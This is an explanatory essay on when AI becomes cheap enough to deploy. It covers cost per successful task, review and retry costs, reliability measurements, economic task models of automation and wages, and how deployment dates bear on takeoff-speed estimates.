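# When capable AI becomes cheap enough to use: cost per task, deployment thresholds and the dating of AI capabilities

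## Why a system that works may not be worth using

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is worth paying for only when the buyer does better with it than with the alternative, which is usually a person who already does the job. Companies and researchers tend to announce a new ability when a system first succeeds at a task, but at that point the work may cost far more than anyone would pay. Years can pass before the price falls far enough for ordinary use, and for some tasks it may never do so. This gap matters for deciding whether a bakery should buy a camera system and for estimating how fast AI could change the world economy.

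TechTarget describes a beverage distributor that considered using AI to set up new customers, a process that took two weeks. AI might have cut that to under half a day, but the system would have cost about as much as the distributor paid its existing team over three years. Even if the system had saved all of the team's wages and cost nothing to run, the distributor would have needed three years to recover the money.

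A system may be able to do a task without doing it reliably or for less than the alternative. A single success shows that it can do the task, but testing its reliability takes repeated runs under varied conditions, and comparing its cost with the alternative takes data on prices and wages. Reliability and cost have become more important as the leading models have become similarly capable. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's survey of the field, describes competition moving away from capability and towards cost, reliability and real-world usefulness.

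### Capability and exposure

Economists who study AI and jobs have mostly focused on capability. They usually measure *exposure*, which is whether AI could technically do a task or speed it up, regardless of cost. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues established this approach in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They had people and GPT-4 rate task descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a person needs with no loss of quality. By this measure, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

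The test does not include price. A tool that halves the time a lawyer spends on a contract would pass even if it cost ten times the lawyer's fee. Eloundou and colleagues stated that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation, and they did not forecast when adoption would come.

Eloundou and colleagues, for example, rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed to language models. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared such ratings with usage records in early 2026, it had not observed Claude doing that task. Across computing and mathematical occupations, the ratings implied that language models could help with 94% of tasks, while Claude's actual use covered 33%. The 33% covers only Claude, so it understates the use of AI as a whole.

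The ratings also become outdated. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that they describe a model from early 2023, and policy studies still rely on them. They cite a replication in which Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with three newer models as raters and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. A high score is a reason to ask about cost, but it doesn't show what the cost would be.

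Some newer measures take cost into account. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as economically exposed only if technology can do a good part of its core well, reliably and cheaply enough that typical employers in a named country would cut human labour on it. The measure specifies a country because wages differ between countries.

### Reliability

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, may succeed at a job today and fail at the same job tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, across one set of general assistant tasks and one set of simulated customer-service tasks. The study also tested the agents with reworded instructions and changed data formats, and deliberately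 caused some of their tools to fail.

An average success rate can hide how inconsistent an agent is. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, because both get the same result every time. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores 0.36. Over the 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, and models newer than mid-2026 may have done better.

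How much a system's mistakes matter depends on whether someone checks its work. A coding assistant that is right nine times in ten can be worth using, because a programmer reads each suggestion before using it. An unattended system that issued refunds with the same accuracy would make the wrong decision for one customer in ten. In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that high-stakes unattended work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, but say they could be wrong.

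When a person can spot a bad result cheaply, an AI system's failures raise the cost of the work by the price of checking and trying again. Other failures, such as deleting a database, do damage that a second attempt will not repair, so the deployer has to put a price on that damage or keep the system away from the job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) accounts for this by comparing people and machines on risk-adjusted cost. By that measure, the same AI can be worth using in one organisation and not in another, even when the tasks are much alike.

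### The cost comparison

A machine is worth deploying on cost grounds when the full cost of getting one acceptable result from it is below the cost of getting that result from the best alternative. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the same rule from the employer's side, comparing wages with the cost of the AI system.

Suppose an office pays a clerk $3 to enter an invoice into its accounts. If software can do the job equally well, $3 is the *deployment threshold*, the highest cost per task at which the software is at least as good a bargain as the best alternative. Each attempt costs 50 cents in software fees and 50 cents for somebody to check it, and half of all attempts fail. If a second try is as likely to work as the first, a good entry takes two attempts on average. The *cost per successful task*, meaning everything the office spends to get one acceptable result, is then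 $2. Dividing that by the clerk's $3 gives a *cost ratio* of two-thirds, and any ratio below 1 means the software is cheaper. If checking cost $1 an attempt, a good entry would cost $3 and the ratio would be 1, which is called *cost parity* when the quality is equal.

Most of the software fee pays for *inference cost*, the cost of running a trained model on a task, as opposed to training it. Each time somebody asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter, the provider spends a little on computing. Providers often charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because the number of tokens per task can rise while the price of each one falls. Consultants told Estrada (2026), writing in *McKinsey*, that companies' savings per token were not showing up in their profits.

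A large computing bill also does not prove that AI is more expensive than human workers. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that computing cost Catanzaro's team far more than its employees did. *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’* (Rogelberg, 2026) presented the remark as a sign that AI is now more expensive than human workers. But Catanzaro was comparing the team's total computing with its total pay, and a deep-learning team presumably uses computing for a lot of work that no employee could do by hand. The cost ratio must compare AI and a person doing the same task. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) also mentions Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm who probably spends more than a salary on Claude. If Linder now does the work of three engineers, the ratio could still be below 1.

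A *fixed cost* stays the same however much work a system does, while a *running cost* rises with use. For AI, the fixed cost includes adapting a general model to one firm's needs. In an example from Brookings, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of their work. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than such a system costs. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers.

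Brookings reports that only 23% of US pay for visual tasks of this kind went to work that AI could do at a saving. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 11% for firms that build their own systems. In its model, a firm can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, and most of the savings come from doing so. Li and colleagues argue that good accuracy may be fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so a firm often does best to automate only part of a task. Both estimates concern computer vision, where the costs are well documented. Li and colleagues expect the share to be considerably larger once language models are included.

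Capability and affordability are therefore more closely linked than they look. Brookings points out that developers could reach almost any level of performance at some price, so a task that AI "cannot do" is often one it could do at a price nobody has yet found worth paying.

### Puzzles, robot arms and driverless cars

Whether a machine costs less than a person depends on the kind of machine. Reasoning models, which are language models that work through many intermediate steps before answering, solved puzzles that earlier systems could not, but the computing for each puzzle cost far more than paying a person to solve it.

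Robot arms can do many repetitive jobs on a factory line. Where wages are low, workers may still cost less than an arm, even one that works perfectly.

Self-driving cars can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Early fleets relied on expensive sensors, especially lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Robot arms and self-driving cars are *embodied AI*, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. Digital AI, such as a spam filter, works only on a computer. The difference affects cost because a developer can copy software to a million users at little expense, but a manufacturer has to build every arm and car.

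### When the machine is already cheap

A system can pass the cost test and still go unused. Anthropic lists legal constraints and the need for particular software or human verification among the reasons why feasible tasks do not appear in its records. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) mentions limited access, integration costs and low demand. A careful cost estimate would include some of these obstacles, but a legal ban would remain however far the price fell.

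Forecasters disagree about how long such barriers last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes both positions. Those who expect slow adoption point to regulatory approval, liability and the work of reorganising businesses. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Those who expect fast adoption point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that very capable systems might help remove the obstacles to their own use. The two precedents are not really comparable, because signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power.

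The delay also means one capability can have several dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed operationally, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Those dates affect estimates of *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability, or modest economic effect, to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts summarises, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Cost matters under Christiano's definition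 because a system that nobody can afford to run adds little to economic output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that cost is also why gradual technical progress could produce a sudden jump in measured output.

### From a cost to a date

The calculation runs in this order:

1. Set the deployment threshold from the cost of the best alternative, normally the wage where the work takes place.
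2. Work out the machine's cost per successful task, including failed attempts, checking and repair. If the evidence is a benchmark result, read the score together with what it cost.
3. Add the fixed costs, hardware among them, and find how much work the machine must do to cover them.
4. Project when the machine's cost will cross the threshold.
5. Allow for firms that will pay more than a worker costs, and for firms that will wait even after the machine is cheaper.
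6. Choose which date to record: the *first demonstration*, when a system first does the task at the stated standard whatever the cost, or the date when it does so at a competitive cost.
7. Carry that date into the estimate of takeoff speed.

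## Setting the threshold: machine cost against the wage

For the office with the invoices, the deployment threshold was the $3 it paid the clerk. Economists study the same threshold across a whole economy with *task models*, which treat production as a long list of tasks and compare what a worker and a machine would cost for each one.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains the idea with a shirt. Producing one involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and arranging delivery. Each task can be done by a person or a machine, including software. Older models leave out tasks and treat output as depending on the total amounts of labour and capital, with better technology making one or the other more productive at everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that this describes robots poorly, because a welding robot adds welding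 to the tasks capital can do without making welders or existing machines more productive.

### The inequality

A firm that wants to keep its costs down gives a task to a machine when

*R* / *m* < *W* / *h*

Here *R* is the hourly price of renting the machine, and *m* is the number of acceptable items it finishes in an hour. *W* is the hourly wage, and *h* is the number of acceptable items a worker finishes in an hour. If a machine spoils half its output, *m* is half the number of items it produces in an hour.

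Both sides are in money per item. The left side is the machine's cost, and the right side is the deployment threshold, provided a worker is the best alternative. Dividing the left by the right gives the cost ratio.

A firm that buys its machines still pays *R* in effect. In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) treat *R* as the sum of the interest the money could have earned elsewhere and depreciation, the value the machine loses as it ages.

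Suppose a warehouse can rent a machine for $10 an hour to do any of three tasks. The table compares the machine with workers paid $24 an hour in one place and $8 an hour in another.

| Task | Machine's items per hour | Worker's items per hour | Machine's cost per item | Worker's cost at $24 | Worker's cost at $8 | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling boxes | 40 | 20 | $0.25 | $1.20 | $0.40 | $5 |
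| Packing orders | 10 | 10 | $1.00 | $2.40 | $0.80 | $10 |
| Sorting returned goods | 2 | 6 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $1.33 | $30 |

Both warehouses should use the machine to label boxes, and neither should use it to sort returns. Packing depends on the wage, so only the high-wage warehouse should automate it, even though the machine and its rent are the same in both. The last column gives the wage at which the two costs are equal, *R* × *h* / *m*.

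A cheaper machine has the same effect as a higher wage. If the rent fell to $5, every break-even wage would halve. The low-wage warehouse would then automate packing, and the high-wage one would automate returns as well. The machine could already sort two returned items an hour before the rent fell, so a list of its abilities would not change.

### From Zeira to Acemoglu and Restrepo

Nakamura and Zeira credit Champernowne with the first task model, in 1961. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Zeira placed such a model inside a growing economy and assumed that new technology reduces the labour a task needs but raises the capital it needs. The technology is then worth adopting only in countries with high productivity, where labour is expensive. Adoption makes those countries more productive still, which helps explain why the gap between rich and poor countries is so large and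 lasts so long.

In Zeira's model, machines reduce the demand for labour in the tasks they take over, but people in the other tasks then work with more capital, so an extra hour of their time is worth more. Their wages rise, which makes further machines worth buying. Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, treats this loop as the source of industrial growth. The loop starts only if the economy is productive enough, and monopolies can prevent it from starting by holding wages down.

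Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that two implications of the 1998 model do not fit the record. The model implies that labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero, but that share has stayed near two-thirds for most of modern history. It also implies that extra labour and capital explain all growth, but economists observe growth beyond what these explain.

Later models add a steady supply of new tasks that only people can do. Nakamura and Zeira also assume that wages always stay high enough for firms to adopt every new machine, which requires new jobs to appear faster than machines remove old ones. They show that unemployment due to automation then dwindles to zero. This result depends largely on the assumption about wages. If wages fell below the cost of the next machine, automation in the model would stop.

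In the model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), researchers choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones, depending on which is more profitable. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less profitable and new tasks more profitable. This can keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance indefinitely. But if capital is cheap enough relative to the wage in the long run, machines eventually do every task.

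### So-so automation

The inequality gives the point at which a firm should switch to the machine, but a firm at that point gains almost nothing by switching. In a third warehouse, where the wage is $11, packing an order costs $1.10 by hand and $1 by machine, so automation saves 10 cents, or about 9%. Where the wage is $24, the same machine saves $1.40 per order, or 58%. The packers lose all of their packing work in both warehouses, despite the difference in savings.

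Acemoglu and Restrepo separate these two consequences. The *displacement effect* is the loss of tasks to machines, which always reduces labour's share of the value produced. The *productivity effect* is the extra demand for labour in other tasks when production becomes cheaper, and it is proportional to the cost saving. When the saving is small, the displacement effect can outweigh the productivity effect, so that total demand for labour falls. They call the machines responsible "so-so technologies" and argue that these threaten jobs and wages more than machines that save a lot.

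Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of automated customer service, which replaced human staff even though most people considered it worse. They were writing in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models, which may save a good deal more. Even so, cost parity only gives a firm a reason to switch. The large gains come later, once the machine's cost is well below the threshold, so a forecaster who expects productivity to jump in the year of cost parity will usually be too early.

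New tasks counteract displacement by raising the demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. Using US industry data, they estimated that displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%.

These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the changes in each industry's labour share, removed what changes in wages and capital costs could explain, and attributed the rest to automation or new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms in an industry gained the power to raise their prices, the resulting fall in labour's share would be wrongly counted as automation.

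### Why the threshold moves

A single warehouse can treat the wage as fixed, but widespread automation changes wages across the economy. Packers who lose their work may accept less pay in other jobs. If the wage in the third warehouse dropped from $11 to $9, a person could pack an order for 90 cents, which would again be less than the machine costs. Workers whose tasks machines cannot do may instead earn more, as in Zeira's loop, which raises the threshold for automating their work.

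Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model both movements together. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can do. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. Machines can do every task below a certain point in the ranking and none above it, and that point rises as technology advances. The tasks are complements, meaning that the economy needs some of each and cannot easily replace one with more of another.

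What happens to wages depends on how much machine capital there is. Let *K* be the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, in units such that one of either does the same work on an automated task. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than the equivalent capital, as long as the automated share of tasks is below

(*K* / *L*) / (1 + *K* / *L*)

This share is one half if capital and labour are equal, and ten-elevenths, or about 91%, if there is ten times as much capital as labour. Beyond this share, too few tasks are reserved for people to occupy everyone, so some people return to tasks that machines can also do. There they can earn only what the equivalent machine costs, so wages fall until people and machines cost the same across the automated tasks.

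Wages can fall abruptly. One of Korinek and Suh's examples assumes ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are very hard to substitute for each other. Wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by roughly 85% from around the 83% mark, with little warning for a worker who watches only pay.

More capital postpones the fall, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. In their simulations, wages rise indefinitely if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times faster but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another simulation, a burst of automation pushes wages down, and they recover once investment catches up.

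These results depend on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh give the brain's finite computing power as a reason to think they do. But people may insist on human priests and judges however capable machines become, and enough jobs of this kind would keep labour scarce.

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) connects pay to computing more directly. Suppose an hour of a translator's work would take five units of computing to reproduce, and each unit could produce $4 of output elsewhere. No employer would then have a reason to pay the translator more than $20 an hour. The task inequality can therefore also be read as a ceiling on the wage, set by the cost of the machine.

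Whether people earn the full ceiling depends on the kind of work. Restrepo calls a task a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production and logistics as possible examples. Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, and people who still do it alongside machines earn exactly the value of the computing their work saves. *Supplementary* work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, can stay the same size while the economy grows. Some of it may remain entirely human, but only because those workers earn less than the ceiling, and at a higher wage it would be cheaper to automate their work.

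Restrepo also distinguishes what AI could do from what is practical. In this model, AGI means knowing how to use computing to do any kind of work, though some work is too expensive to do this way. When computing is scarce, firms automate a task some time after AI first becomes able to do it, and wages adjust gradually. When computing is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and the people who did it can lose income suddenly. Cost delays deployment only in the first case. A real economy could go through both, with firms automating cheap tasks immediately and expensive ones once enough computing is available.

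As computing keeps growing, labour's share of income in Restrepo's model falls towards zero, yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. Since markets send workers where they add most, they must earn at least as much outside the zone. The argument covers workers as a whole, so those with particular skills can still lose. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone needed land or energy too, workers there would have to outbid the AGI economy for them.

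Restrepo's guarantee sounds far more optimistic than the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh, and much of the difference comes from their starting points. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage peaks under partial automation, then falls under full automation to what it would be with no automation at all. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing. Workers today already benefit from a lot of machinery, so neither result rules out their losing part of what they now earn.

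The right wage to use in a forecast depends on how many people the machine would displace. A firm considering a tool for a few hundred specialists can use the current wage. Someone estimating when AI will be cheaper than most office workers should try a range of wages, because displacing that many people would change wages.

### From tasks to the whole economy

The same reasoning can produce an estimate for national output. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the overall productivity gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

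To find the share of tasks affected, Acemoglu starts with those exposed to AI and keeps only the ones that would be profitable to automate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* reports that about 20% of tasks are exposed, based on Eloundou and colleagues, and that 23% of those would be profitable to automate, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than about 0.66% over ten years, which implies an average saving of roughly 14% on the affected tasks.

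Each number can be disputed, and because the method multiplies them, an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. This puts 40% of labour income in the exposed group, almost twice Acemoglu's share. With the other numbers unchanged, the estimated productivity gain would also nearly double.

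The profitable share is the weakest of the inputs because it comes from an MIT study of computer vision alone, while the exposure ratings concern language models. Li and colleagues find that the profitable share for vision rises sharply when one service supplies every firm that does the same task, which is how companies already sell language models. The 23% is therefore probably too low for language models, but we can't derive the correct figure from a study of computer vision.

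Costs also fall, so a profitable share measured at one set of prices goes out of date. If every exposed task became profitable while the average saving stayed at 14%, the gain would be almost 3% instead of 0.66%. But the average saving would change. Tasks already past the threshold would save more with each price cut, while tasks that had only just crossed it would save very little, just as the packing machine saves little at a wage of $11. How much the total gain rises depends on how many tasks are close to the threshold and how far the price falls after they cross it.

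*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Multiplying shares by savings captures only the gains from doing existing work more cheaply. The calculation has no term for new tasks, even though in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework new tasks always raise both productivity and the demand for labour.

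It also has no term for AI that speeds up research. Restrepo's model suggests how much that could matter. If AI only produces goods, long-run output grows at the same rate as computing. If AI also does the scientific work, output grows at that rate multiplied by (1 + 1/*β*), where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With *β* equal to 2 and computing growing at 10% a year, output would grow at 15% instead of 10%. Those numbers only illustrate the formula, and they describe an economy with AGI and abundant computing, which is very different from the one Acemoglu set out to measure.

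## Working out the cost of one successful task

The machine's cost per successful task, which has to be compared with the wage, is harder to find than the wage because providers publish the price of running a model rather than the price of a usable result. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, a model from 2025, imply that generating a draft of a professional task cost about 76 cents, while a finished task cost about $307, including the cost of having an expert check the draft and redo the failures.

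### Attempts and successes

Let *c* be the cost of one attempt and *p* the probability that it succeeds. Suppose for now that anyone can spot a failure immediately and for free. The user pays *c* for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start again. If *X* is the expected cost of one success, then

*X* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*X*, which gives *X* = *c* / *p*

The cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so a 50-cent attempt that works half the time costs $1 per success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare models, and treats the cost as infinite when a model never succeeds. For each problem, it uses the cost of the model or of a human expert, whichever is lower. Which model is cheaper depends on the task. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost $15.33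 per problem, while o1, a reasoning model with a much higher price per token, cost $2.85. On two-digit addition, o1 cost about 400 times as much as Llama.

For an agent, *c* has to cover the whole run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a coding agent sends its history back to the model with each new request, so the final answer accounts for only a small part of the tokens. Calls to outside tools add to the cost.

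The formula also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which is often badly wrong. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 161 workflow tasks, such as sorting email and coordinating calendars. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70.8% of the tasks every time and 80.8% at least once, so it failed 19.2% of them all three times. Its average success rate was therefore between 74% and 78%. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, independently of the others, the model would have failed all three times on fewer than 2% of tasks. The tests used a low-randomness setting, which probably made the repeats more alike, but some tasks were clearly beyond the model.

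An average success rate combines tasks that need one attempt with tasks that no number of attempts will finish. Calculating the cost per success, *c*/*p*, separately for each type and length of task is safer, since success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### Checking and repair

Somebody usually has to look for the failures. If checking costs *k* per attempt, a user who keeps trying until a result passes pays

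(*c* + *k*) / *p*

This is the calculation behind the $2 invoice, where the software and the check cost 50 cents each and half the attempts failed.

A user could instead make one attempt and have a person repair whatever fails. If a repair costs *r*, the expected cost is

*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*r*

When the person has to start from scratch, *r* equals *H*, the full human cost of the task. For the invoices, that gives $0.50 + $0.50 + half of $3, or $2.50.

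Setting this cost equal to *H* gives the break-even success rate:

*p* = (*c* + *k*) / *H*

The invoice software has to succeed more than a third of the time to be worth trying. Retrying until an attempt passes has the same break-even rate, because (*c* + *k*)/*p* is less than *H* exactly when *p* is greater than (*c* + *k*)/*H*. So if one attempt is worth making, another is too, provided the odds of success have not changed. Below the break-even rate, every retry adds to the expected loss.

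*ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software projects that use AI agents, splits the human part of the cost into review and rework. The cost of review is the number of checks times the hours per check times the reviewer's hourly cost. The cost of rework is the chance of rejection times the hours of repair times the same hourly cost. The hourly cost is "fully loaded", which normally means it includes pay, benefits and overheads.

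### How review shrinks the saving in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) supplies a figure for each of these terms. The benchmark, which OpenAI published, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts then compared each model's work with a human's, with neither labelled.

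The cost analysis covers 220 of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours experts reported by the median wage for the occupation, which gave an average human cost of $361 for 404 minutes of work. They based the cost of review on the time graders took to assess a piece of work for the first time, which averaged 109 minutes, or $86. They counted a draft as a success if the grader preferred it to the human's version, which happened with 39% of GPT-5's drafts.

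Their "naive" ratio divides the human cost by the model's fee and ignores quality. It makes GPT-5 474 times cheaper than the expert, which implies a fee of about 76 cents. Trying GPT-5 once, reviewing the draft and redoing the failures by hand costs

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

An expert who allows up to *n* attempts before taking over pays

(*c* + *k*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / *p* + (1 − *p*)ⁿ × *H*

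The first part is the cost of the rounds of drafting and review, which stop at the first success. The second is the cost of the human work if all *n* attempts fail. As *n* grows, the total cost approaches (*c* + *k*)/*p*, or about $222 for GPT-5.

The table turns the published savings into cost ratios.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the human's | Model fee only | One try, then redo | Retry until one passes |
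|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.0002 | 1.11 | 1.89 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.0008 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 0.002 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

After counting review and failed attempts, GPT-5 saves $54 a task with one try, or about $139 with unlimited tries, rather than the apparent $360. Each attempt costs $86.76 to run and review, and doing the task by hand costs $361, so the break-even success rate is 24%. GPT-4o's success rate is lower than that, so using it costs more than doing the work by hand, and retrying increases the loss. If review were free, GPT-5 would break even by succeeding once in 474 attempts.

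The one-try figure is more dependable because it needs only the average success rate. The retry figure assumes that a rejected task has the same chance of success on the next try, which the Claw-Eval results make doubtful. Patwardhan and colleagues note a bias in the other direction, because a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

By these numbers, the model's price matters little when a person checks everything. If GPT-5 were free, the one-try cost would fall from $307 to $306. Even a free model that never failed would cost $86 a task, a ratio of 0.24. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes the same argument about time. Lijo calculates that review alone limits GPT-5's speed gain to about 3.6 times, or 1.12 times if every failed draft needs redoing from scratch. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described models as roughly 100 times faster and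 cheaper than experts.

Newer models do better. In updated *GDPval* results from 2026, the top model matched or beat the expert about 74% of the time. If its drafts cost as little as GPT-5's and review still cost $86, one try would cost about $181, half the human cost. Part of that improvement comes from counting ties as successes.

Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates leave out the cost of reviewing the human's work, which supervisors often do, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes by the model. The prompts also contain all the necessary context, which someone in an office would have to write down. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* adds that the task writers used language models to make some tasks harder, and that it is unclear how this affects how well the tasks represent ordinary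 work.

Patwardhan and colleagues warn that median wages probably understate what such experienced workers cost. Using a higher wage would hardly change the ratio of human to machine cost, because nearly all of the machine's cost is also expert time, so doubling the wage would roughly double both.

### Errors that get past the checker

A checker will miss some errors. If a share *e* of accepted results contain an error, and each of those results costs *L* to deal with later, the machine's cost per accepted result rises by *e* × *L*. The person's cost should likewise include the cost of their own mistakes.

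Suppose one in 50 of the software's accepted invoices is wrong, compared with one in 200 of the clerk's, and a wrong payment costs $40 to sort out. Including that expense raises the software's cost per accepted invoice from $2 to $2.80 and the clerk's from $3 to $3.20. The software is still cheaper, but its cost has risen from 67% to 88% of the clerk's.

The cost of a missed error is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Lijo's solution is to calculate how high it would have to be to cancel the saving:

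break-even error cost = saving per task / extra errors per task

For the invoices, that is $1 divided by 0.015, or about $67. Lijo applies the same formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a client could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, which seems unlikely.

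More checking reduces these errors but costs more. In Lijo's model, the longer a checker goes without finding an error, the less likely they are to find one in the next minute, so they should stop when another minute costs more than it is likely to save. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is about 12 minutes.

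A more accurate model therefore saves checking time at first, but the errors that get through don't fall until the model is accurate enough to leave unchecked. Showing that its error rate has fallen to 0.85% takes about 350 audited drafts in a row with no errors. The exact results depend on how Lijo models the search, but making work easier to check helps regardless.

Checkers who trust a model too much save time but miss more errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that could look up figures in company filings. Planted errors appeared in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer was told this rate, it caught every error. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. With the time values Lijo set, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later work. The experiment did not test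 human reviewers, but firms already use AI to check AI.

### Measurements from 2026

Claw-Eval reports costs for seven models on its workflow tasks. Ye and colleagues divided each model's cost for three runs by the share of tasks it passed all three times.

| Model | Cost per run | Tasks passed all three times | Cost per task passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
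| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 42.2% | $0.50 |

The models rank very differently by price than by score. Gemini 3 Flash comes sixth by score but is the cheapest per solved task. GLM-5-Turbo solves almost as many tasks as GPT-5.4 at about a fifth of the cost.

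These figures cover only computing and leave out the cost of fixing failures. Opus costs 58 cents more per run than Gemini 3 Flash and solves another 22.4% of the tasks. If a person checks every result and the checks cost the same for both models, Opus is cheaper overall whenever a failure costs more than about $2.60 to fix, which is a few minutes' work at office wages.

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of a harder job, in which five agents wrote new tasks for training another model. A task was usable only if the other model solved it sometimes but not always, and it had no serious defects such as a leaked answer. An attempt cost between $0.50 and $5.77, but a usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, because only 10% to 21% of attempts produced one.

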